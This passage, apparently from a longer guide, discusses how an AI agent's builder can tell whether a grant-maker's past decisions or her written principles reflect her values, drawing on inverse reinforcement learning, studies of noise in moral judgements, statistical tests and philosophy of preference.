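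These methods can work very well with enough data. Rawat and Rust describe a version that predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in data not used to train it. Another version learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Lind has made 200 decisions, so her builder can estimate at most a handful of weights.

### Cake, toast and temptation

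A model that fits a person's past decisions well can still give the wrong values. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' example, Alice says she wants toast. Suppose she picks cake eight times out of ten. If all ten choices reflect what she wants, cake scores ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, higher than toast.

Now suppose that Alice is sometimes tempted, and that when she is, she always takes the cake. Only her calm choices then reveal how much she values each option:

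| Choices made under temptation | Calm choices | Cake's share of calm choices | Cake's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 cake, 2 toast | 80% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 3 cake, 2 toast | 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 1 cake, 2 toast | 33% | −0.69 |

Alice's ten choices are the same in every row, but in the last row she prefers toast. If *t* is the share of choices made under temptation, she chooses cake in (0.8 − *t*)/(1 − *t*) of the calm ones, so she prefers toast once *t* passes 60%. Observing a thousand more of her choices would give a better estimate of the 80%, but it wouldn't reveal *t*, because she would choose cake 80% of the time in every row.

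More detail about each occasion would help, such as whether Alice ordered the day before or while standing in front of the cake. But someone would still have to decide whether the choices she makes in advance better reflect her values. Alice might think she is too strict with herself when she orders ahead.

Lind's builder has the same problem. Suppose Lind visited most of the nine charities before funding them. If meeting the staff clouded her judgement, the builder should discount those grants. But if she learned things on the visits that weren't in the charities' accounts, those grants are some of her best-informed decisions.

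### Why behaviour and simplicity aren't enough

Alice's case is an example of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a "planner", which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. They prove that even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward function into the same actions.

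The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. Three absurd explanations of Lind do extremely well by this measure:

- She values nothing and mechanically carries out a fixed response to each application.
- She values doing exactly what she does in each case, and succeeds every time.
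- She hates everything she does and reliably picks the worst option.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of Lind's behaviour, which any explanation has to be able to generate. A sensible explanation would also have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is longer but don't prove it. They do show that a sensible explanation is about as simple as one that reverses both Lind's values and her planner, which produces the same behaviour because the two reversals cancel out.

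Which explanation of Lind's past decisions is right matters a great deal if the agent decides on her behalf, because an agent that had her values backwards would try to bring about what she least wants. It doesn't matter if the agent only predicts her decisions in familiar situations, where the explanations make the same predictions.

A builder can use more than simplicity to infer what someone values. People regularly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. A builder needs some of these too. They could come from Lind's written principles or from her own views on which decisions were mistakes, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with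 something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### Building known biases into the model

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to model specific biases. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. Someone with this bias takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Their program estimates a person's tastes, beliefs, impatience and how random their choices are at the same time.

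In one test, a simulated person ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that assumed the person was not impatient inferred a preference for donuts. But on the way to the café, the person had taken a longer route that avoided a donut shop, which makes sense for someone who expects to give in to temptation. Evans and colleagues' model, which allowed for impatience, therefore gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café.

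Of 50 human judges who saw the same three trips, 54% also chose the café, with a margin of error of seven points. That is close to both the model's answer and an even split. The agreement doesn't show that the model was right, since there was no real diner to ask. Evans and colleagues want better standards than human judgement for testing such programs.

The detour is still useful for interpreting a real record. Suppose Lind asked a colleague to handle all applications from charities run by her friends. That would suggest she doesn't trust her own decisions about them, so a builder should be wary of any of the nine grants that went to a friend's charity before she did so.

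A builder has to know which biases to include, and no list will be complete. The builder can try to learn the biases from data instead, but Skalse and Abate report that an attempt ran into significant practical difficulties. They don't expect anyone to have a fully accurate model of human choice, except possibly in very narrow areas.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a slightly wrong model of how a person behaves can lead to a very wrong inference about what they value. The result applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to fire an engine. For any record of such actions, the paper shows how to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. This person behaves oddly at precisely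 the actions in the record, which real people are unlikely to do.

Their second result is more encouraging. Under certain conditions, the error in the inferred weights has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred weights and the true ones. *D* measures how much the person's real choices differ from the model's, averaged over the situations they meet, and *c* reflects how sharply the probabilities of their choices respond to a change in the weights. Halving *D* halves the limit on the average squared distance. The main condition is roughly that if an option becomes less attractive as the weight on something rises, it never becomes more attractive again as that weight rises further.

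The limit is useless if *c* is close to zero. In the formula *r = b − w·m*, changing *w* doesn't change *r* for an applicant with no missing months, and 170 of Lind's 200 cases had none. A builder can estimate *w* only from the other 30, and even those won't help much if most of those decisions were obvious.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model behave more like the players, its estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. They could do this because they had a good imitation of the players to copy from and knew where the pad was. Lind's builder has no known answer against which to check an estimate of Lind's values.

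This only partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single correct reward function. Their result suggests that small mistakes about a person's biases usually do limited harm if the builder's overall model of the person is roughly right. Alice's case is consistent with that, since ignoring a temptation that controls 70% of her choices is a large mistake.

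### Different values, identical choices

Some ambiguity remains even if the model of how someone chooses is perfect. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone can't distinguish a reward function *r* from any other of the form

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

where *h* can assign any number to each situation. This holds however rich the data are. In effect, *h* moves rewards and penalties to earlier or later points in a sequence without changing which actions are best.

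For Lind, this could be the difference between disliking thin reserves themselves and disliking what they lead to. Suppose a grant is worth two points, but the project has a 30% chance of collapsing, which would lose ten. The expected loss is three points, so she refuses. She would also refuse if she didn't mind collapses but took three points off for thin reserves. Suppose a guarantor then cuts the chance of collapse to 10%. The expected loss from a collapse drops to one point, so she should make the grant if she cares about collapses, but still refuse if she cares about the reserves themselves. An agent can't tell from her earlier refusals which it should do.

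*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to a much wider range of situations and actions. It adds that a person's behaviour doesn't determine the rewards for anything they never do, which is a mathematical version of the problem with the distant vase.

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that one option in each situation has a known value, as in the earlier example, where every refusal scored zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, a model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the values wrong. A better solution is to observe the person in two settings where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. Lind's decisions before and after the arrival of a guarantor could help separate the two explanations, if her values stayed the same and she understood how much safer the grants had become. Rawat and Rust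 also point out that there is relatively little work on inferring the values of people who don't choose optimally, which is the case that matters here.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that many programs predict behaviour when their builders want to know about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so used to buy only small bags. Because the bags empty quickly, the pantry orders bigger ones. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

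They also describe an audit of Facebook that found something similar. The program that ranks posts placed those by friends of a different race lower, even though users said they valued them equally. Users may have given the answer they thought they should. But the audit didn't find the same pattern in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where users choose more deliberately, and in a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Quick choices therefore seem to be worse evidence of what people want than slow ones.

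Experts' decisions have the same problem. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet Kleinberg and colleagues know of no program trained on radiologists' diagnoses that takes fatigue into account. Baseball umpires call strikes in a rough oval, although the rule book defines a rectangle. A program trained on their calls would learn the oval. Lind's reserves rule is like the rule book's rectangle, except that she wrote it herself and can change it to match her past decisions if she decides they were better.

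Kleinberg and colleagues admit that nobody has a general method for inferring mental states from behaviour. But they suggest comparing quick behaviour with more deliberate behaviour, and collecting careful judgements on a small sample to help interpret the rest. Lind could reconsider ten of the 30 low-reserve applications without time pressure. If most of the decisions she reversed were ones she had made late in the day, the builder would have a reason to give less weight to her other late decisions. Ten cases could reveal only a large effect. She should see only what was in the file at the time, because knowing how a grant turned out might lead her to reverse her decision.

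## Finding out why a decision departed from the principles

Lind's nine grants may have different causes, and the builder's response should depend on the cause. If she funded a charity by mistake, the agent's rules should stay as they are. If she was following an exception she forgot to write down, the builder should add it. But people also contradict themselves for no reason that anyone can find, so the builder should start by estimating how many departures to expect from someone who means to follow the rule.

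### How often people change their answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who repeatedly decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including their years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Each person took part in three to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and judged 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and switched which patient appeared on the left so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs.

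When people were shown the same pair repeatedly, on average 6–20% of their answers differed from the one they usually gave. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same from a smaller study. In the larger of its two experiments, 52 people judged kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They went against their usual answer about 1% of the time on easy pairs and 12–14% on controversial ones. All but five of them changed their answer to a repeated pair at least once.

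Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people gave answers that went against their usual choice. They took longer over those answers (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one of the pairs), and they wavered more when their estimated weights rated the two patients nearly equal. They had to confirm each choice before moving on, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. So asking Lind "are you sure?" would probably catch few of her lapses.

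The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, whereas Lind is experienced at her job. But experienced people can be inconsistent too. Mullainathan notes that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

People whose answers are unstable are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how often they changed their answers and by how much their apparent weights shifted between sessions. Models trained separately for each person had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2, an old and small language model, on everyone's answers together. Its gap was only five points, but it did worse for every group. Some error is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, an agent that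 always predicts their usual answer will still be wrong in one case out of five.

People who answer consistently don't necessarily describe accurately how they decide, though. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to score how much each fact had influenced them, then compared those scores with weights learned from the participants' choices. The mismatch was largest among the people whose answers were most stable, probably because they relied on very few facts but still reported others as important. That difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and there was no significant difference when people ranked the facts or described their strategy in words. Still, Lind's written principles could be inaccurate even if her decisions turn out to be very consistent.

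### Whether nine departures are too many

Suppose Lind always means to follow the reserves rule, but for each applicant below the line there is a probability *e* that she decides the other way. If her lapses are independent of each other, the probability of at least nine in 30 cases is

$$P(X \ge 9) = \sum_{i=9}^{30} \binom{30}{i}\, e^i (1-e)^{30-i}$$

The answer changes a great deal within the range that Keswani and colleagues observed:

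| Noise (*e*) | How often she would agree with herself | Expected departures in 30 | Probability of nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 3 | 0.002 |
| 15% | 75% | 4.5 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 68% | 6 | 0.13 |

At 10% noise, nine departures would be very surprising, and something else must explain at least some of them. At 20%, they could easily be lapses. The builder can't conclude anything from the count until someone measures Lind's *self-agreement rate*, which is how often she gives the same answer when she sees the same case again.

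The second column of the table shows how that rate depends on the noise. Lind agrees with herself if she gives her usual answer both times or goes against it both times, so the rate is (1 − *e*)² + *e*². At 10% noise, that is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%.

Measuring the noise in Lind's decisions takes many repeated judgments. If she judged 30 applications twice, she would agree with herself about 25 times at 10% noise and about 20 times at 20%, but luck could easily move either count by two or three. Judging 100 applications twice would distinguish the two rates much better, if she were willing to do it.

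The repeated cases should also resemble the 30 in which the rule applied. Most people rarely change their minds about easy cases, so an average over all 200 applications could make Lind look far more consistent than she is about a good charity with five months of reserves. Her lapses also may not be independent. If she made four of the nine grants on one exhausting afternoon, they are closer to one lapse than to four, and the table understates the likelihood of noise.

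### An exception that Lind didn't write down

An *unstated exception* is a condition that a person regularly applies and would endorse, but left out of the text. To find one, the builder can look for something that the funded charities have in common and the refused ones mostly lack. In Lind's files, it is whether she had funded the charity before:

| Applicants with under six months of reserves | Funded | Refused |
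|---|---|---|
| Existing grantees | 8 | 3 |
| New applicants | 1 | 18 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if previous funding made no difference. There are 14,307,150 ways to pick nine charities out of 30, and 3,190 of them include at least eight of the 11 existing grantees, so the probability is about 0.0002.

Suppose the rule became "never fund an organisation with less than six months of reserves, unless it is an existing grantee, in which case fund it". Lind's decisions would then depart from it in four cases instead of nine: the three existing grantees she refused and the one new applicant she funded. At 10% noise, four or more mismatches in 30 would happen about 35% of the time, so noise could explain the remaining four.

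That version is probably too strong, because Lind might only mean that existing grantees are *allowed* to have thin reserves. The three refusals would then also fit the text, leaving only one mismatch. But the agent could no longer tell from the text what to do with an existing grantee, so the fit would improve partly because the text requires less.

A builder who tries enough exceptions will eventually find one that fits by chance. If 20 independent, irrelevant facts each have a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A language model could suggest hundreds of candidates in a minute, and 30 yes-or-no facts about each charity can be combined into 435 pairs. One cautious correction is to multiply the probability that an exception fits by chance by the number of candidates tried. For Lind's exception, the corrected probability would be convincing if the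 builder had tried 20 candidates (0.004), but only barely if they had tried 200 (0.045). The count has to include ideas that the builder dropped after a glance at the files.

The 35% figure has the same weakness, because the builder chose the exception to fit those 30 decisions. A fairer test would be to write the exception down now and test it on the next applicants with low reserves. At Lind's usual rate, though, only about one application in seven will be relevant.

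Even a pattern that isn't a coincidence may have a different explanation. Existing grantees might be the charities whose staff Lind had met, or the ones a board member supported. She might also have promised some of them several years of funding, in which case she had less choice than it appears from the file.

A real pattern in Lind's decisions does not necessarily belong in the rules. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions and concluded in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges seem to treat noise as signal. Lind might likewise have reacted to something she would call irrelevant if she noticed it. Even if the statistics suggest that she treats existing grantees differently, only she can say whether she wants the agent to do the same.

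### The grant to a friend

The one new applicant that Lind funded was a charity led by an old friend. One such grant is unsurprising, since at 10% noise she would make about two lapses among the 19 new applicants. If no other friend was among them, a single random lapse had a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5%, of being the grant to the friend's charity. That figure is weaker evidence that the friendship mattered than it seems, because the builder noticed the friendship only after seeing the grant and might have been just as struck by a shared home town.

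Lind may have favoured her friend, but she may also have known something useful about him, such as how well he had managed a charity through an earlier shortage of money. The file would be missing that fact, and she might give it the same weight if she learned it about a stranger.

The other 170 applications could help, because some may also have come from friends. If Lind funded weak applications from friends but refused similar ones from strangers, favouritism becomes more likely. If her friends did no better than anyone else, the builder has little reason to suspect favouritism in this decision.

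The builder should keep this grant separate from the other eight. An exception for organisations that Lind already knows well would cover all nine, but the agent would then apply it to every friend who asks for money.

### Causes, signs and responses

More than one cause can apply to the same grant, and none of the signs below is conclusive.

| Cause | Likely sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Lind decides differently when the same file comes back | Keep the rule and give the departure no weight |
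| Vague wording | Lind and the builder disagree about whether the rule applied | Define the term, then count the departures again |
| Unstated exception | The departures share a fact that Lind thinks should matter | Add the exception to the text |
| Facts missing from the record | Letters, calls or earlier accounts explain the decision | Complete the record, then check whether the case is still a departure |
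| Outside constraint | Minutes or contracts show that Lind had little choice | Don't use the case as evidence of her values |
| Temptation or bias | The departures share a fact that Lind thinks should not matter | Keep it out of the rules and, where possible, out of the agent's inputs |
| Changed mind | The departures begin at a certain date and continue | Ask Lind to confirm her new view and rewrite the clause |
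| Principle written for an audience | The clause comes from a public document, and Lind's private instructions differ | Ask for a private version, and whether she promised anyone the public one |

A *real conflict* is a departure that remains once the builder has ruled out noise, missing facts and unstated exceptions. Real conflicts arise when the person was biased, changed their mind, or wrote the principle for an audience. Without knowing the cause, it's hard to decide sensibly whether the agent should follow the principle or the past decision, though the cause alone doesn't settle the question.

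Vague wording is the easiest cause to check. The builder can remove Lind's decisions from the 30 files and ask her to mark which charities had less than six months of reserves. If she counts signed pledges as reserves and the builder didn't, some of the nine may have had at least six months all along. Chen and colleagues, who studied what people want from AI, list this kind of mismatch as one explanation for a gap between priorities and ratings, and distinguish it from a lack of self-knowledge. A builder who skips the check could conclude that Lind departed from her principles when she only defined reserves differently.

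### Tests that separate the causes

Blind re-presentation means showing Lind an old application without telling her that it is old or what she decided. It is the best test for noise, and it works even if the builder starts with only the nine departures. If all nine were lapses and her decisions have 20% noise, she should fund only about two of them the second time, and the chance that she would fund five or more is about 2%. The test is therefore more informative than the original count, which couldn't rule out 20% noise. The builder should mix in some of the 21 refusals, or Lind may guess why she is seeing these files again.

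If Lind funds eight of the nine again, she had some stable reason for funding them. If she funds about half, they may be close calls on which she has no settled view, so the agent should be wary of treating either answer as hers.

The kidney researchers could easily disguise repeated cases because each patient was a short list of facts, but Lind will remember a charity she visited. The builder can change the charity's name, location and other identifying details and wait several months before showing her the case again. However, removing too much detail could hide the reason for the grant.

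Presenting a case again can't separate a good reason from a bias, because both will produce the same answer. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a mathematical model of people who evaluate candidates, in which each judgement combines the candidate's true quality, a bias that stays with the evaluator, and noise that varies from one occasion to the next. Averaging an evaluator's judgements removes the noise but leaves the bias. If Lind judged her friend's charity ten times, the average would give the builder a more precise estimate of her opinion, but it would still include any favouritism.

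To detect a bias, the builder has to vary the fact that may have caused it. In a matched pair, two applications are identical except for one fact, such as whether a friend or a stranger with the same experience leads the charity. Lind sees the two versions some weeks apart, among other files. The same method can test the exception for existing grantees, or separate its effect from that of having met the staff.

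One pair proves very little, because Lind might answer differently even if nothing had changed. At 10% noise, she would give different answers to two showings of an identical file 18% of the time. Among ten pairs, the builder should expect about two disagreements by chance, while five or more would happen only about 2% of the time. The direction of the disagreements also matters, because noise should make her favour the new applicant about as often as the existing grantee. A clear result would show that the fact affects her decisions about imaginary applications, but, as in the experiment with the mice, she may act differently when the consequences are real.

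Dates help show whether the person changed their mind. Suppose all nine departures came in the later half of the 30 low-reserve cases. If their order were random, the probability of that would be about 0.0003. The builder would have to choose the dividing date for an independent reason, such as a new strategy or a change of staff, because searching for the date that gives the sharpest split creates the same problem as searching for exceptions.

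The date of the rule also matters. If Lind made all nine grants before she wrote it, they might have convinced her that she needed it. An agent that treated them as exceptions would then repeat the decisions she was trying to stop.

Comparing models fitted to earlier and later decisions is less reliable, because the models can differ even when the person's rules haven't changed. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session of a person's answers and found that models of the same person disagreed on about 20% of possible cases. When they did the same with simulated participants who followed a fixed set of rules perfectly, the models still disagreed on 11%. More than half of the apparent change came from having just 60 choices per session.

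Even a genuine trend in someone's decisions can have more than one explanation. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants, especially those whose answers were stable, relied on fewer facts over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an agent should follow their later choices. Or they may just have been tired, in which case their earlier choices are a better guide. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which from the choices alone, so they recommend also collecting people's reasons.

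Asking Lind for her reasons can also mislead the builder. Chen and colleagues cite research by Petter Johansson and others showing that people can explain choices they did not make. Lind could give a thoughtful explanation for a grant that was really a lapse. The builder should ask her about checkable facts, such as whether a donor had phoned or which version of the accounts she had read. Her answers can reveal missing facts and outside constraints even if she is wrong about her motives.

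It also helps to ask Lind for her reasons before showing her any statistics. Once she hears that eight of the nine charities were existing grantees, loyalty to grantees will seem the natural explanation, whether or not she thought of it at the time. If she mentions loyalty unprompted, that is better evidence that it was her reason, though still not proof. To check whether she wrote a principle for an audience, the builder could ask what she would tell a deputy who would make the next ten decisions and keep the instructions private.

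### When a model of the person outperforms the person

If some of a person's decisions are noise, a model of their usual way of deciding might make better decisions than they do. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists who had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced their judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared the psychologists' judgements and the models' predictions with those diagnoses.

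The model did better than the psychologist it copied in 86% of comparisons, though usually by a small margin. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the 861 patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of comparisons.

He also worked out when a model should win:

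$$r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

*R<sub>s</sub>* is how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's answers, and *R<sub>e</sub>* is how well the best weighted sum predicts the truth. *G* is the correlation between those two sums. *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it is positive when the judge notices something real that a weighted sum can't express.

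The first part of the formula is what the model gains by being consistent, and the second is what it loses by being simple. With Goldberg's average values (*G* = 0.68, *R<sub>e</sub>* = 0.46, *R<sub>s</sub>* = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08), the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.045. The psychologists had some insight that their models missed, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than that insight improved it.

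Later work makes the result weaker evidence that a model has captured someone's judgement. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviews five comparisons, including one in which students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with actual grades, and models of the judges reached 0.50. But models with random weights reached 0.51, as long as each factor counted in the right direction, and equal weights reached 0.60. The judges' main contribution was knowing which factors mattered and in which direction, since their particular weights did no better than random ones.

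Dawes also describes an apparent exception, a study of 43 loan officers who tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and models of the officers 72%, although the models did better after Goldberg rescaled the data. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time. That is encouraging for a simple rule like Lind's, if its purpose is to avoid charities that are about to collapse.

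The advantage also seems to be smaller for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies and found that models beat the people they copied in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10 for experts. The gain was also 0.03 in the four tasks that used someone's opinion as the standard, rather than an objective outcome or a test score. Those tasks are the closest to Lind's situation.

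Goldberg could check his models against the patients' diagnoses. If Lind cares only about whether a charity survives, the builder can likewise check the model against what happened to the charities. Otherwise, there is no independent record of which decisions were right by her values. The best check is then probably her own verdict after careful reconsideration, and a model that disagrees with that verdict isn't obviously an improvement on her judgment. Because the model is a weighted sum, it would also turn the "never" in her rule into a factor that others could outweigh.

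An agent that consistently copies a person's decisions will also copy their consistent mistakes. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) presents a theoretical model in which an algorithm can remove the bias in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. The noise acts like accidental experiments. If Lind always refused new applicants with thin reserves, nobody could learn how such grants turn out, but a few inconsistent approvals would provide examples. Without enough such exceptions, the algorithm will preserve the bias or make it worse.

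A simple model of Lind's 200 decisions would probably ignore the grant to her friend, because one case has little effect on the weights. If she had funded eight friends, the model would have learned to favour friends. It would learn to favour existing grantees in the same way, even if Lind said when asked that they should meet the same standard as everyone else.

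## Deciding whether the text or the conduct should govern

Suppose Lind agrees that existing grantees may have thin reserves, and the builder adds that exception to her text. Eight of her nine grants then fit her principles, but the grant to her friend's charity still doesn't. Suppose also that this grant survives every test. Lind funds the disguised application again when a friend leads the charity, but turns it down when a stranger with the same experience does. Nothing in the letters or accounts explains the difference. When the builder asks, she says she would make the grant again but doesn't want a rule that favours friends.

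Now a second friend's charity applies. It is new to the foundation and has four months of reserves. The rule forbids the grant, but Lind paid the only time she faced a similar case. The builder already knows what she wrote and what she did, so more evidence won't help much. Someone has to decide whether the agent should follow her rule or her past decision.

### The case for conduct

The best argument for following conduct is that choosing means giving something up, which stating a principle often doesn't require. Murray Rothbard argues in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that people spend their limited time, money and energy on the ends they value most, so their choices demonstrate what they prefer. On this view, if Lind drops a principle as soon as it requires a large sacrifice, she never valued it very highly.

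The argument is weaker for Lind than for someone spending their own money. The foundation paid for the grant, while Lind might have lost a friend by refusing it. Her choice may therefore show how much she wanted to avoid that loss, and very little about how she thinks the foundation should spend its money. Writing her rule is also a choice with consequences if an agent will apply it to real applicants.

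Revealed preference theory is a more technical case. The economist Paul Samuelson started it in 1938 because he wanted economics to stop relying on utility, which nobody could observe. He looked for conditions that consistent choices should meet. For example, someone who picks A when B is available shouldn't later pick B when A is available. Later economists showed how to turn a finite set of consistent choices into a formula that scores the options, and economists now use such formulas to predict choices they haven't observed.

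Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates this research programme from two philosophical claims. One is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The other is that a preference simply is a pattern in someone's choices. The second claim would mean that Lind's choices can't misrepresent her preferences, but only in a technical sense of "preference". Beck points out that an economist who accepts this claim can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind. A builder who wants the agent to continue Lind's pattern of choices therefore needs a separate argument that those choices deserve to be repeated.

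Choices can also mislead anyone who doesn't know what the person believed at the time, and *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) rejects revealed preference theory partly for that reason. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2021) answers this kind of objection by using beliefs only to describe the options, and still treats preference as behaviour. Someone who eats wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream would count as choosing avocado. That reply is good enough for Lind's grant, since the builder has already checked what Lind knew.

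Describing her options is harder. Beck discusses an example of Thoma's in which a woman drinks coffee one day and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. She looks inconsistent if the options are "coffee" and "tea", but not if one of them is "tea before an important meeting". Lind refused 18 of 19 new applicants with thin reserves, and the one she funded was a friend's charity. If that charity belongs with the other 18, an agent that follows her conduct should refuse the second friend too. If friends' charities are a separate kind of option, she funded the only one, and the agent should fund the second. Her choices can't show which description the agent should use. Someone has to decide whether friendship should count before the agent can follow her conduct, and that is most of what the builder wanted to know.

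The theory doesn't explain the grant either. If a preference is just a pattern of choices, then "Lind funded the charity because she preferred to" means only that she funded it because she funded it. The agent needs to know why she funded it before it can use that grant to decide a new case. Loyalty to a particular friend wouldn't be a reason to fund the second applicant, but a general reluctance to disappoint friends would.

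Amartya Sen's criticism applies even if the agent knows exactly what Lind believed. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", which *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes at length, Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes them feel sick is acting from sympathy, while someone who feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act has a commitment. People who act on commitments sometimes choose what is worse for themselves, so their choices may not show what would benefit them.

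Lind might have funded her friend out of sympathy, meaning that refusing would have made Lind herself miserable, or out of a commitment to loyalty. Some of her refusals may also have been acts of commitment, if she badly wanted to help but kept to her rule. Sen thinks that telling these motives apart takes introspection and discussion as well as observing choices.

Hausman agrees that choices and preferences differ, but he thinks economists' concept of preference already includes commitments. For him, a preference is a person's ranking of the options by everything they consider relevant. If Lind knew the facts and funded her friend, that suggests she ranked the grant first. But this inference assumes that she could compare the options fully and that her ranking determined what she did. Hausman regards such assumptions as idealisations that real people only approximate.

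Lind may have had no ranking of loyalty against fairness to other applicants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can't always weigh their values against each other on one scale. On this view, a single score is reasonable for decisions like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, but not for serious dilemmas. Even if Lind couldn't rank the two values, she still had to answer her friend by the deadline. The grant would then record what she chose without showing that she thought it was better.

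### The case for the text

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives a reason to side with what Lind wrote. Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to determine what he does. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he has but wishes he weren't acting on. Sen proposed a similar idea, a ranking of preference rankings. Someone who prefers lamb may wish they liked vegetarian food more, and sometimes order it for that reason.

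Lind's rule could express a desire of this kind. She wants to help her friends, but she doesn't want that desire to affect who gets the foundation's money. An agent that made similar grants would give more influence to the motive she was trying to control.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have more authority. Lind might also wish she were less rigid about rules, and might have mixed feelings about that wish. Frankfurt's answer was that the series of desires about desires ends when a person decisively identifies with one of them. That would help with the unwilling addict, who clearly sides with one desire, but less with Lind, who stands by both the rule and the grant.

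Another argument for the text is that people sometimes restrict their own future choices because they expect to choose badly, as Jon Elster discusses in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). This argument doesn't depend on which desire is more truly hers. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. Although his begging was also a choice, the crew were right to ignore it because he had foreseen it and told them what to do.

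Thomas Schelling, who wrote several essays on self-command, was less sure that a person's earlier wishes should always override later ones. He considered a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic even if she pleads for it during labour. She may have foreseen that she would plead but misjudged the pain. So an advance instruction is most convincing when the person foresaw the later wish and understood what having it would be like.

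Lind's "never" is less explicit than the instructions Ulysses gave. If she wrote it after another friend's charity went bankrupt and lost the foundation's money, the agent has a good reason to hold her to it when friends apply. If she copied it from another foundation's handbook, she may not have thought about friends. The builder should ask her where the rule came from, because the answer could matter more than how strongly she worded it.

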